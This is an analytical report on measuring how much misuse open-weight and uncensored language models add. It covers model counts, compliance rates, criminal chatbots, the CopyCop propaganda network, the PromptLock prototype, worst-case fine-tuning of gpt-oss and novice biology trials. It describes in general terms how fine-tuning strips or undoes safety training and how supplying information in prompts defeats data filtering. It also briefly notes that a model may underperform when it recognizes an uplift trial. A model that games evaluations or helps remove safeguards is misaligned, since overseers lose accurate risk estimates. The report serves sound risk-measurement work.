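10a Labs did not measure precision or recall. Its count of 3,471 originals would imply a true number of about 4,460 if precision were 90 percent and recall 70 percent, or about 2,560 if precision were 70 percent and recall 95 percent. Lin and colleagues' classifier scored nearly 99 percent on both measures, but they tested it on 2,436 models whose descriptions made the answer fairly clear. It may do worse on models with vague or missing descriptions, the ones that make a classifier necessary. However, the researchers also gave harmful prompts to 84 models the classifier had selected and judged all 84 to be uncensored.

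Newer figures rely only on the labels uploaders give their models. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models labeled as altered by one technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, based on several labels. These counts rise when people upload more altered models, but also when more uploaders start using the labels.

All of these totals are limited as measures of uplift because the tenth uncensored version of a base model adds as much to the count as the first but gives users little they could not already get. A single user of the automated tool covered 72 families of base models in 79 days. Better measures would be the number of base models with at least one uncensored version and the time from each model's release to its first uncensored version.

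The published figures for downloads, which may be a better guide to which versions matter, also conflict. The journal version of Sokhansanj's study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found that compressed models made up 47.5 percent of uploads but only 10.1 percent of downloads. If correct, the download figure would undermine 10a Labs' argument that uncensored models come into use through repackaging. But the same study attributes 21.5 percent of all downloads to one account, which 10a Labs lists as the largest repackager. The 10.1 percent figure is therefore probably too low, perhaps because the analysis of compression excluded a third of the uploads for lack of clear information.

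Another figure changed as people repeated it. Sokhansanj found that models from the top five accounts received 60.6 percent of downloads. The paper's abstract attributes that share to the top 5 percent of accounts, which would be 65 accounts. 10a Labs then cites the top 5 percent as having produced 60 percent of the models.

### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj also tested how often uncensored models comply with unsafe requests. In the September 2025 preprint, they complied with 74.1 percent on average, compared with 18.8 percent for unmodified models. The journal version, published in October, reports 80.0 and 19.2 percent, based on 20 uncensored models, five unmodified ones and 50 prompts. 10a Labs quotes the preprint's figure.

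The change probably comes from the scoring. An AI model judged whether each answer complied, and Sokhansanj replaced the judge between versions. On 300 manually labeled answers, the first judge agreed with the compliance labels 89.0 percent of the time, and the second, GPT-5, agreed 99.7 percent of the time. The journal figures are therefore better to use, although one person wrote all the manual labels. Sokhansanj (2026) later published a two-page correction to the article, which anyone quoting its figures should consult.

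The gap between the modified and unmodified models is far larger than the differences among models within each group, whichever version one uses. The percentages depend heavily on the prompts and the comparison models. At least 11 of the 50 prompts test Chinese rules, including requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty and for help organizing an unauthorized strike. A model that writes the poem counts as complying with an unsafe request. Among the five unmodified models, one complied with 39 percent of the prompts, and the other four averaged about 14 percent.

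Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with a different set of 55 prompts. Their uncensored models answered 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent for the others. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, so an evasive reply that used none of them would also have counted.

### From an answer to a harm

A compliance rate measures how often a model answers, not whether its answers are useful. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counts vague responses as partial compliance and includes them in the 80 percent figure. It also found that some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. If compliance measured ability, the larger models should usually have complied more often.

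A model that complies with harmful requests may still be bad at carrying them out. *Malla* (2024) compared four models without filters, and the two open ones were worse at writing malicious code and phishing messages than two older OpenAI models. Open models have improved greatly since then, but compliance and ability still differ. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, in September 2026. With its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts.

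That 12 percent success rate is not reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72 percent. The real figure could be much lower, because a model that fails on a particular vulnerability may keep failing in the same way. Developers who want to know what a fine-tuned model could do have to test its abilities directly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

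Removing safety training could also make a model less capable. Sokhansanj argues that people can get compliance without sacrificing capability. The study's evidence is that only about 3 percent of the modified models' answers were nonsensical or failed with an error, but a model can write coherent text and still have become worse at programming or chemistry. The study did not give each modified model and its original the same general capability tests, which would answer the question.

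Whether these models' capabilities lead to harm depends on what people do with them, and criminals do use them. Suppose that 1,000 people who intend to commit fraud each ask an uncensored model for help, and it complies with 800. If one answer in eight is good enough to use, and half of the people who get a usable answer act on it successfully, there are 50 frauds. Suppose also that 40 frauds would have succeeded without the model, using a search engine, a hosted service or the person's own skill. The uplift is then 10 frauds, an increase of 25 percent. An unmodified model might have answered only 190 of the requests, but this fourfold difference in compliance is almost no help in predicting the number of additional frauds.

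All of these numbers are invented, and the uplift could be much larger in other circumstances. A model that guides inexperienced people through a task step by step might help many who would otherwise have given up. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research center, told NPR that he worried most about models encouraging isolated people to act. A test of a model's accuracy would miss that effect.

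### Reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse

Many people who download these models have no harmful purpose. NPR reports that law enforcement may use them to simulate terrorist attacks, and that they can help security researchers and people trying to catch criminals. Security testers need software that will attack systems they have permission to attack, but a hosted chatbot may refuse because it cannot verify that permission. Safety researchers also need models without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares released models with versions that have had their safeguards removed, to encourage developers to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

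Safety training also causes over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A novelist writing a murder scene or a nurse asking about overdoses can run into this. Lin and colleagues found 390 models whose descriptions mention medical advice or anatomy, and the paper lists this among "malicious functionalities." Many people who want medical answers from an uncensored model probably just want an answer without a lecture, though some will misuse what they learn.

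Sexual fiction seems to be a much more common purpose than hacking. In the same study, 3,446 models advertise sexual role-play and 2,369 sexual storytelling, while 413 advertise offensive cybersecurity. A model can appear in several categories. The researchers treat sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, which is hard to justify when adults write legal fiction for themselves. But the category also includes role-play about child sexual abuse, which they found on one commercial site with more than 14,000 active users. The published totals don't separate role-play about child sexual abuse from legal fiction.

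The developer of the automated tool told NPR that an AI model is an information tool like a search engine, and objected to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. That is a serious argument about who should set the limits, but it isn't evidence of how many people the models help or harm. Counts of downloads or applications don't measure that either, because a penetration tester and a criminal hacker would install the same file.

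Hugging Face tries to restrict models based on their purpose. Its rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but a model without safety training was not necessarily designed for either. In October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber use. According to Stokel-Walker, the same creator still offers another uncensored version of GLM-5.3 under a name that doesn't mention attacks.

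## Cybercrime and propaganda incidents traced to open language models

Counts of uncensored models and the applications built on them do not show whether anyone has used them to commit a crime. Two studies led by the computer scientist Zilong Lin came closer to showing this by examining services offered to users, some of them openly criminal, and identifying the model each one ran. The first, *Malla*, covers 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest.

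### Criminal chatbots in 2023

The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums for chatbots advertised as able to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They found 14 such services and obtained copies of nine, mostly by paying. Three other sellers took payment and delivered nothing.

The researchers identified the model behind seven of the nine services. They identified four from source code, network traffic or a hosting page. For the other three, they trained a classifier to recognize a model from its answers. Its precision and recall were both 87 percent in testing, and its results matched the services' claims or evidence from their traffic. But it could choose among only six models, so it would have misidentified any other model.

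Six of the seven services ran on models hosted by OpenAI, and one ran on an altered version of Meta's Llama 2. The paper describes four of the seven as using "uncensored" models, but three of those four used older OpenAI models available only through the company's API. The researchers also found 198 free chatbots with similar purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two platforms that supply models for people to build on. Only two of the 198 used open-weight models, partly because of the models the platforms offered.

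In January 2024, OpenAI retired two of its older models, and three of the services stopped working. The one built on Llama 2 was still running in March, and Meta could not have shut it down in the same way. The study does not report whether customers of the three services that stopped working gave up or switched to other services.

Sales figures are poor evidence that criminals used these services. One service took in $28,325 from 84 payments in less than two months, but it was among those that never delivered what the researchers had paid for, and other buyers made the same complaint.

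*Malla* also compares the chatbots' phishing emails with ones written before ChatGPT existed. In the study, 83 people read a mix of emails without sender addresses or links. They recognized 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69 percent of the older ones. In 2023, these services seem to have produced less convincing emails than criminals already had, although they could still have helped someone write more of them. Models have improved so much since then that the result does not show how convincing their phishing emails would be today.

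### Uncensored services in 2025

For the second study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text generation. They identified models behind 65 of the sites, and 52 of those offered at least one uncensored open-weight model. They identified the models on 30 of the 52 from network traffic, and the rest from settings pages or user discussions.

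| Sample | How the researchers found it | Models identified for | Used open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground services, 2023 | Searches for terms related to language models | 7 of 14 | 1 |
| Free chatbots, 2023 | Searches of two platforms that supply models | 198 of 198 | 2 |
| Websites, 2025 | Mostly searches for terms such as "uncensored" | 65 of 188 | 52 |

Open weights account for 14 percent of the identified services in the first row and 80 percent in the last, but this difference is not evidence that criminals switched to open models. The 2025 search started from terms associated with uncensored models, so it was bound to find many of them. It would have missed a criminal service that quietly resold access to a hosted model.

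Of the 52 websites, 37 offered sexual role-play and only 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Seventy-one percent of the sites also let users choose a closed or censored model, so knowing that someone used one of these sites would not reveal which kind of model they chose.

Lin and colleagues then searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models. Of 16,106 listings, 32 were relevant. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. This is better evidence of criminal interest in open models, but it can't be compared with interest in hosted models because the researchers did not search for the names of hosted models.

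Some of these attributions depend on what sellers claim. The 2025 paper repeats a report that one of the 2023 services ran on GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, although *Malla* had traced the same service to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Sellers have good reason to advertise a special model when the product is a hosted chatbot with a prompt attached. Neither study traced a service's output to a victim.

### A propaganda network with its own models

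CopyCop, a Russian influence network, is one of the clearest cases of a real operation using open-weight models. It sets up fake local news sites, fills them with rewritten articles and uses some of them to launch invented stories about Western and Ukrainian politicians. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, presents evidence that the network generates articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. It also concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

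The evidence includes chatbot remarks left in some articles, one of which gave the chatbot's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. At a public event in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. Footage from his interview with French television showed code that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future's analysts also found that infrastructure linked to him had a login page for chatting with self-hosted models.

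Together, these findings make it very likely that CopyCop runs its own models, but the evidence for any particular model is weaker. The analysts named two candidates partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions. The report calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in another, and the knowledge cutoff it cites for that model is two months later than the one in the leaked remark. Chatbots often get such dates wrong, so the mismatch doesn't rule the model out. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a news-based incident database, omits this uncertainty and presents the use of Llama 3 as fact.

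CopyCop existed before Meta released the open model Llama 3 in April 2024. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* dates the network's discovery to early March 2024 and describes extensive use of generative AI. Llama 3 therefore cannot explain why CopyCop exists or why it began using AI.

It is harder to tell whether output changed. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new sites in 2025 and calls this a significant expansion, but its *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* reports that the network had registered 120 sites in three days in May 2024. Registering a website also doesn't require a language model. Article counts would be a better measure. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts the network's earlier output at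 more than 19,000 articles a month, but Recorded Future's 2025 report gives no monthly total for comparison. The network did begin publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A language model makes that easier, but the network could have done the same work with a hosted model.

Recorded Future's 2024 and 2025 findings on CopyCop's reach concern different kinds of content. In 2024, it found that few people on social media were spreading the network's AI-generated content. In 2025, it reported high engagement with targeted stories such as deepfakes and staged interviews, which it attributes largely to a Moscow organization working with Dougan. The rewritten articles mostly serve to make the sites look real. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished news. The higher engagement with targeted stories is therefore not evidence that a language model made the network more effective.

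Recorded Future describes CopyCop's methods as "broadly unchanged" and considers the local models "likely a constraint." Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the leftover remarks suggest the operators struggled to get usable text. The switch to open weights may therefore have lowered the quality of the articles. Dougan may have accepted this because he disliked the slant of Western models, and because no company could cut off his access to a local model.

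### What a comparison would look like

DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and shared infrastructure with CopyCop, allows the before-and-after comparison that is missing for CopyCop itself. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. After that it published AI rewrites, and text left in one of them named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the source. A model can be wrong about its own identity, but the date of the change is clear because the copying stopped.

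The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed for two months before the switch, so the researchers used a busier earlier period as the baseline to avoid overstating the effect. Their measure of topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost double, although it is an increase of 55 percent. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones.

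Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time. Hamas also attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave every news site more to publish. Still, their study is much better evidence of an effect than a leaked remark showing that a site used AI, because it includes an estimate of what the same operation produced without AI.

The comparison is between a hosted model and copying, so it does not measure the uplift from open weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a site could publish 100 articles a day by copying and 240 with either a hosted or an open model. If its operators can always get access to a hosted model, the open model adds nothing. If bans would keep them off hosted models half the time, they would average 170 articles a day without the open model, so the open model adds 70. To estimate the actual uplift, an investigator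 would need to find out how often companies that host models interrupt such operations and how quickly the operators return.

Researchers could count the articles on CopyCop's archived sites month by month and use the leftover remarks to estimate when the network changed models. Comparing CopyCop with another Russian network that kept its methods the same over that period would help separate the effect of the new model from that of elections or larger budgets.

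### The ransomware that came from a university

In late August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET found the files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious software for scanning. ESET (2025) reported that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Because ESET had the program itself, it could identify the model with much more confidence than was possible in the CopyCop case.

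PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype. The doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built it to study whether language models could carry out such an attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, and that it did not work outside the laboratory.

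Accounts differ on how badly ESET erred. iTnews reports that the company mistook the files for working ransomware made by criminals. ESET's post describes PromptLock as a proof of concept or unfinished work that nobody had seen in an attack. On September 3, ESET added a note about the university study but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That may be true of the software, but it had no criminal operation behind it and no victims. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) therefore classes the event as a hazard, not an incident.

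The case is useful for measurement because the incident was correctly attributed to an open model but caused no harm. A list of crimes involving open models compiled from the first headlines would have wrongly included it. Checking for actual victims would have caught the error, but identifying the model more carefully would not have.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) found that even modest open-weight models could perform the main stages of a ransomware attack in controlled tests, although its prototype lacked several abilities that real attackers rely on. The paper concludes that this kind of automation lowers the barrier to entry. Whether it would lead to more attacks depends on how much easier it is to use than the ransomware that criminals already buy or rent, and on whether a lack of software is what holds would-be attackers back.

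### Who can see the misuse

Infosecurity Magazine covered PromptLock alongside a report on criminal use of Claude, Anthropic's hosted model. One criminal used Claude to make tactical decisions and write ransom demands, and North Koreans used it to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. A reader could easily conclude that criminals use hosted models and that open models are a concern for laboratories.

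As with reports of CSAM, part of this contrast comes from who is able to look. Anthropic can search its own records, but Meta has none for a copy of Llama on a server in Moscow. If a record contains both kinds of case, the true ratio of open to hosted misuse is

open ÷ hosted = (recorded open ÷ recorded hosted) × (detection rate for hosted ÷ detection rate for open).

Suppose investigators have published 90 cases involving hosted models and 10 involving open ones. If they detect 30 percent of hosted cases and 1 percent of open ones, there were actually 300 hosted cases and 1,000 open ones. If they instead detect 10 percent of open cases, there were only 100 open cases. Nobody has measured either detection rate for crimes like these.

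The known cases involving open models are also unrepresentative, and may make users of these models look less competent than they are. Investigators learned about CopyCop's models because its operators published text without checking it and Dougan talked about his work in public. A more careful group could run the same models for years without anyone finding out.

Cases involving hosted models usually come with much more detail. A company can reconstruct an operation from a user's requests, including failed attempts, while investigators of local use often have only the finished text or program. Hosted models could therefore seem more central to crimes than they were, because the published account covers every task the model performed but may omit work the criminal did elsewhere. Disclosure is also voluntary, so a company with no published cases may have found misuse and chosen not to report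 it.

Evidence from 2026 shows that the two categories increasingly overlap. 10a Labs describes a commercial platform that sells access, through a single interface, to 144 models, including well-known closed models and uncensored open ones. The platform also commissioned its own uncensored model, and 77 projects on GitHub use either that model or the platform's interface. Another 110 of the uncensored applications in the census refer to Telegram, where people can use such a model through a chat without downloading anything. In these cases, requests go through a server whose operator may have no interest in looking for crime. The census covers software and does not connect any of it to particular attacks, so it cannot show how criminals divide their work between open and hosted models.

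Companies that respond to cyberattacks are well placed to find out which language models attackers use, because victims call them regardless of the tools involved. For each case, they could record whether they found signs of a language model, which model it was and how they identified it. Most entries would probably be "unknown," since a phishing email seldom contains evidence of which model, if any, wrote it. If the companies also published the share of unknown cases, readers would know how much of the crime is missing from the comparison between open and hosted models.

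## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

Some harms are too rare and too severe to measure by tracing cases. If an open-weight model helped someone make a biological weapon, a record of that one event would come too late and would be little help in estimating a rate. Developers therefore test what a model can do before release to try to estimate uplift. In the past they mostly reported how often a new open model refused harmful requests, which describes only the version they upload. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI instead tried to make its own gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it.

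On one set of written questions about biological threats, the model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline.

### A simulated attacker with a large budget

OpenAI imagined an attacker who knew machine learning well and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which only slightly reduced its general ability. They then trained it further on biology, using specialist material and web browsing, and on cybersecurity, using hacking competitions.

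OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with those of o3, one of its leading closed models at the time. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. No version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the researchers estimated the model would need 367 attempts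 at each professional-level competition problem to solve three quarters of them. Newer open models have made those cybersecurity scores obsolete.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capabilities already available from open models without substantially advancing them. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests before the weights were released.

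The choice of comparison affects this conclusion in two opposite ways. OpenAI compared a worst-case fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned, which makes the added risk look larger than it was. But in biology, it also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals and was never available to the public. OpenAI treated that version as an upper limit on what someone could extract from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. If real attackers would have gotten much less out of o3, this comparison makes the added risk look too small.

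### From a test score to a harm

Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that OpenAI considered bottlenecks, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure. If a plot requires four steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each, the plot succeeds about 6 percent of the time. A model that raises the chance at one step to 90 percent raises overall success to about 11 percent. If the novice cannot obtain the materials, the same model does not raise the chance of success at all, even though its test score is just as high.

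Outsiders may also get more dangerous capabilities out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI's simulated attacker had far more money than a typical hobbyist, but a fine-tuning community has years to work, and only one member has to succeed for everyone to get the result. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were small and its software tools basic. Because the released weights never change, anyone could repeat the tests every year with the best current methods, and any rise in scores would show how much the original study had missed.

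*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may also do worse in an uplift trial than in real use if it recognizes the trial.

The largest gap is between how well a model answers questions and what a person can do with the answers. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group. Nobody knew whether the model's answers would help a beginner in a laboratory.

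### Trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial of that question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

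Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

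Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

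This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

A second trial found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI scored higher than the experts.

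The models alone often did better than the novices using them, and Zhang and colleagues infer that participants failed to get the most out of the models. This result also means that a participant could have achieved a large uplift by copying answers, so the trial measures something close to the models' own test scores. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience mattered in the cell culture task, but nearly all their participants were beginners.

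Smaller trials by companies fall between these results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, supported only by descriptive statistics.

All these ratios compare AI with no AI, so they could be much larger than the uplift from one new open-weight model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that measured this uplift more directly. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam in October 2026, the company gave ten novices access to Beam and ten others access to Kimi K3, an existing open model. Each novice had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, and an expert scored the plans.

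The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI. If nobody could have scored above zero using only the internet, three nonzero scores out of 20 would be worrying.

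Even if a trial measured uplift precisely, it would not show how much the risk of an attack changes. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate depends on a judgment about how much a lack of laboratory skill limits such outbreaks, which no trial of novices can test.

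### Ten small steps

Small increases from successive releases can also add up, as Williams and colleagues warned. Suppose 2 percent of novices who attempt a dangerous laboratory task succeed using only the internet, and developers agree to release a model only if it raises the success rate by less than one percentage point over the best open model already available. Ten successive models that each add 0.9 points would all meet this condition, yet together they would raise the success rate to 11 percent.

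| Release | Success rate | Increase over previous release | Increase over internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1st | 2.9% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 4th | 5.6% | 0.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 7th | 8.3% | 0.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 10th | 11.0% | 0.9 points | 9.0 points |

Every release passes, but novices now succeed more than five times as often. If the developers had instead allowed a total increase of three points over what novices achieve with the internet alone, the fourth release would have failed.

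The small steps are also almost impossible to measure. A trial would need roughly 14,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the seventh step, from 7.4 to 8.3 percent. Detecting the whole increase from 2 to 11 percent would take only about 115 people per group. A developer could therefore test each model honestly against the previous one, find no significant difference, and miss a real increase every time.

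Developers can reply that each controls only its own release. Suppose the seventh developer withholds its model and a competitor publishes an equivalent three months later. If 1,000 people attempt the task every year, the delay prevents about two successes. The developer could not have prevented the first six steps, so blaming it for the full increase would overstate its effect.

This reply is sound for a company that releases a single model. It is weaker for a company that takes several of the steps itself. For example, the open models Reflection AI compared Beam to include successive versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. The reply also doesn't help a government, which can make rules for all ten releases and so needs to know the total. OpenAI similarly warned in its study that a series of open releases could push capabilities to a high or critical level without any single large jump, and recommended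 considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

Regular trials with an internet-only group would measure the total. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months, separately from commercial releases, because rigorous studies take too long to fit companies' schedules. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to run them, more than cost.

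### Knowledge the model never learned

Whether a fine-tuning community can recover a capability depends on whether safety training suppressed it or the model never acquired it. Developers can try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability by removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents, including some harmless ones, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

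The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of text). Fine-tuning had typically undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Filtering thus increased the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge more than tenfold.

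The protection failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt, as a web search might. None of the defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion, and a larger model might be better at working out what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with test questions, so the study does not show how much filtering would hinder a person in a laboratory.

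OpenAI's results were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later found that safeguards developers add after the initial training improve safety but leave harmful knowledge from that training in place.

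Filtering should work best for harms that require specialized knowledge. It would do little against phishing, for example, because a model that can write an ordinary business email can write a fraudulent one. As with Stable Diffusion, it would also do little to reduce total harm while an unfiltered model of similar ability remained available.

### Release rules since 2024

In 2024, the NTIA reviewed open weights for the US government and considered whether they made it easier for non-experts to design chemical or biological weapons, which is a question about marginal risk. It noted that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards worked, and that closed models might offer significant additional protection.

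Özcan and colleagues reviewed policy in the EU, the US, China and the UK and found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release the weights of an advanced model. They propose tying the degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

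Developers largely choose their own tests. Reflection AI considers marginal risk in its release rule. It rated Beam's risk "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially increase the threats beyond those from similar open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam ranked first of 13 open models with 61 percent, but four others scored at least 60 percent. That lead is negligible by a marginal standard, but an absolute standard would give a different impression, because even the worst of the 13 scored 48 percent and 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert.

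Reflection AI ran these biology tests with Beam's safety training in place. Removing refusals probably would not have changed the knowledge scores much, because Beam refused only about 5 percent of questions on the one knowledge test where the company counted refusals. Further training in biology, as in OpenAI's study, could have changed them more. Reflection AI also filtered sexual content and personal information from Beam's training data, but says it will tailor filtering to individual harms in future models.

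Meta released an even larger open model the day before Beam. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model received additional safety training and met the thresholds in the company's own framework, and that a full evaluation report will follow. The announcement gives no results for versions that other people might fine-tune. Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the risks of the original Muse Spark acceptable, but it assessed use within Meta's hosted AI service, so that finding does not apply to downloadable weights. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

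Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that neither new model matched the best Chinese open models on a widely used test of computer tasks. That test does not measure danger, but the result illustrates a limit of marginal rules. A developer whose model trails the best open ones can usually show that it adds little, so such a rule mainly restrains the leading developer, and only if that developer has adopted it.

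## Combining partial records into one estimate

Each record of abuse covers only part of the path from a model file to a victim, so an analyst who wants to know how much abuse a release added has to combine several records. The analyst first estimates how much abuse occurred, including unrecorded cases, and then estimates how much would have occurred without the release. Statisticians have methods for both steps, but the records on AI-generated abuse violate some of their assumptions.

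### Two lists and an unseen total

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists first used it to count fish, by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many fish in a second catch had marks. If n₁ cases are on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two hotlines search separately for AI-generated abuse images. Hotline A records 2,000, hotline B records 1,000, and 200 images are on both lists. A found a fifth of B's images, so it has presumably found about a fifth of all images, which makes the total about 10,000. Together the hotlines have found 2,800 different images, which leaves about 7,200 that neither has found.

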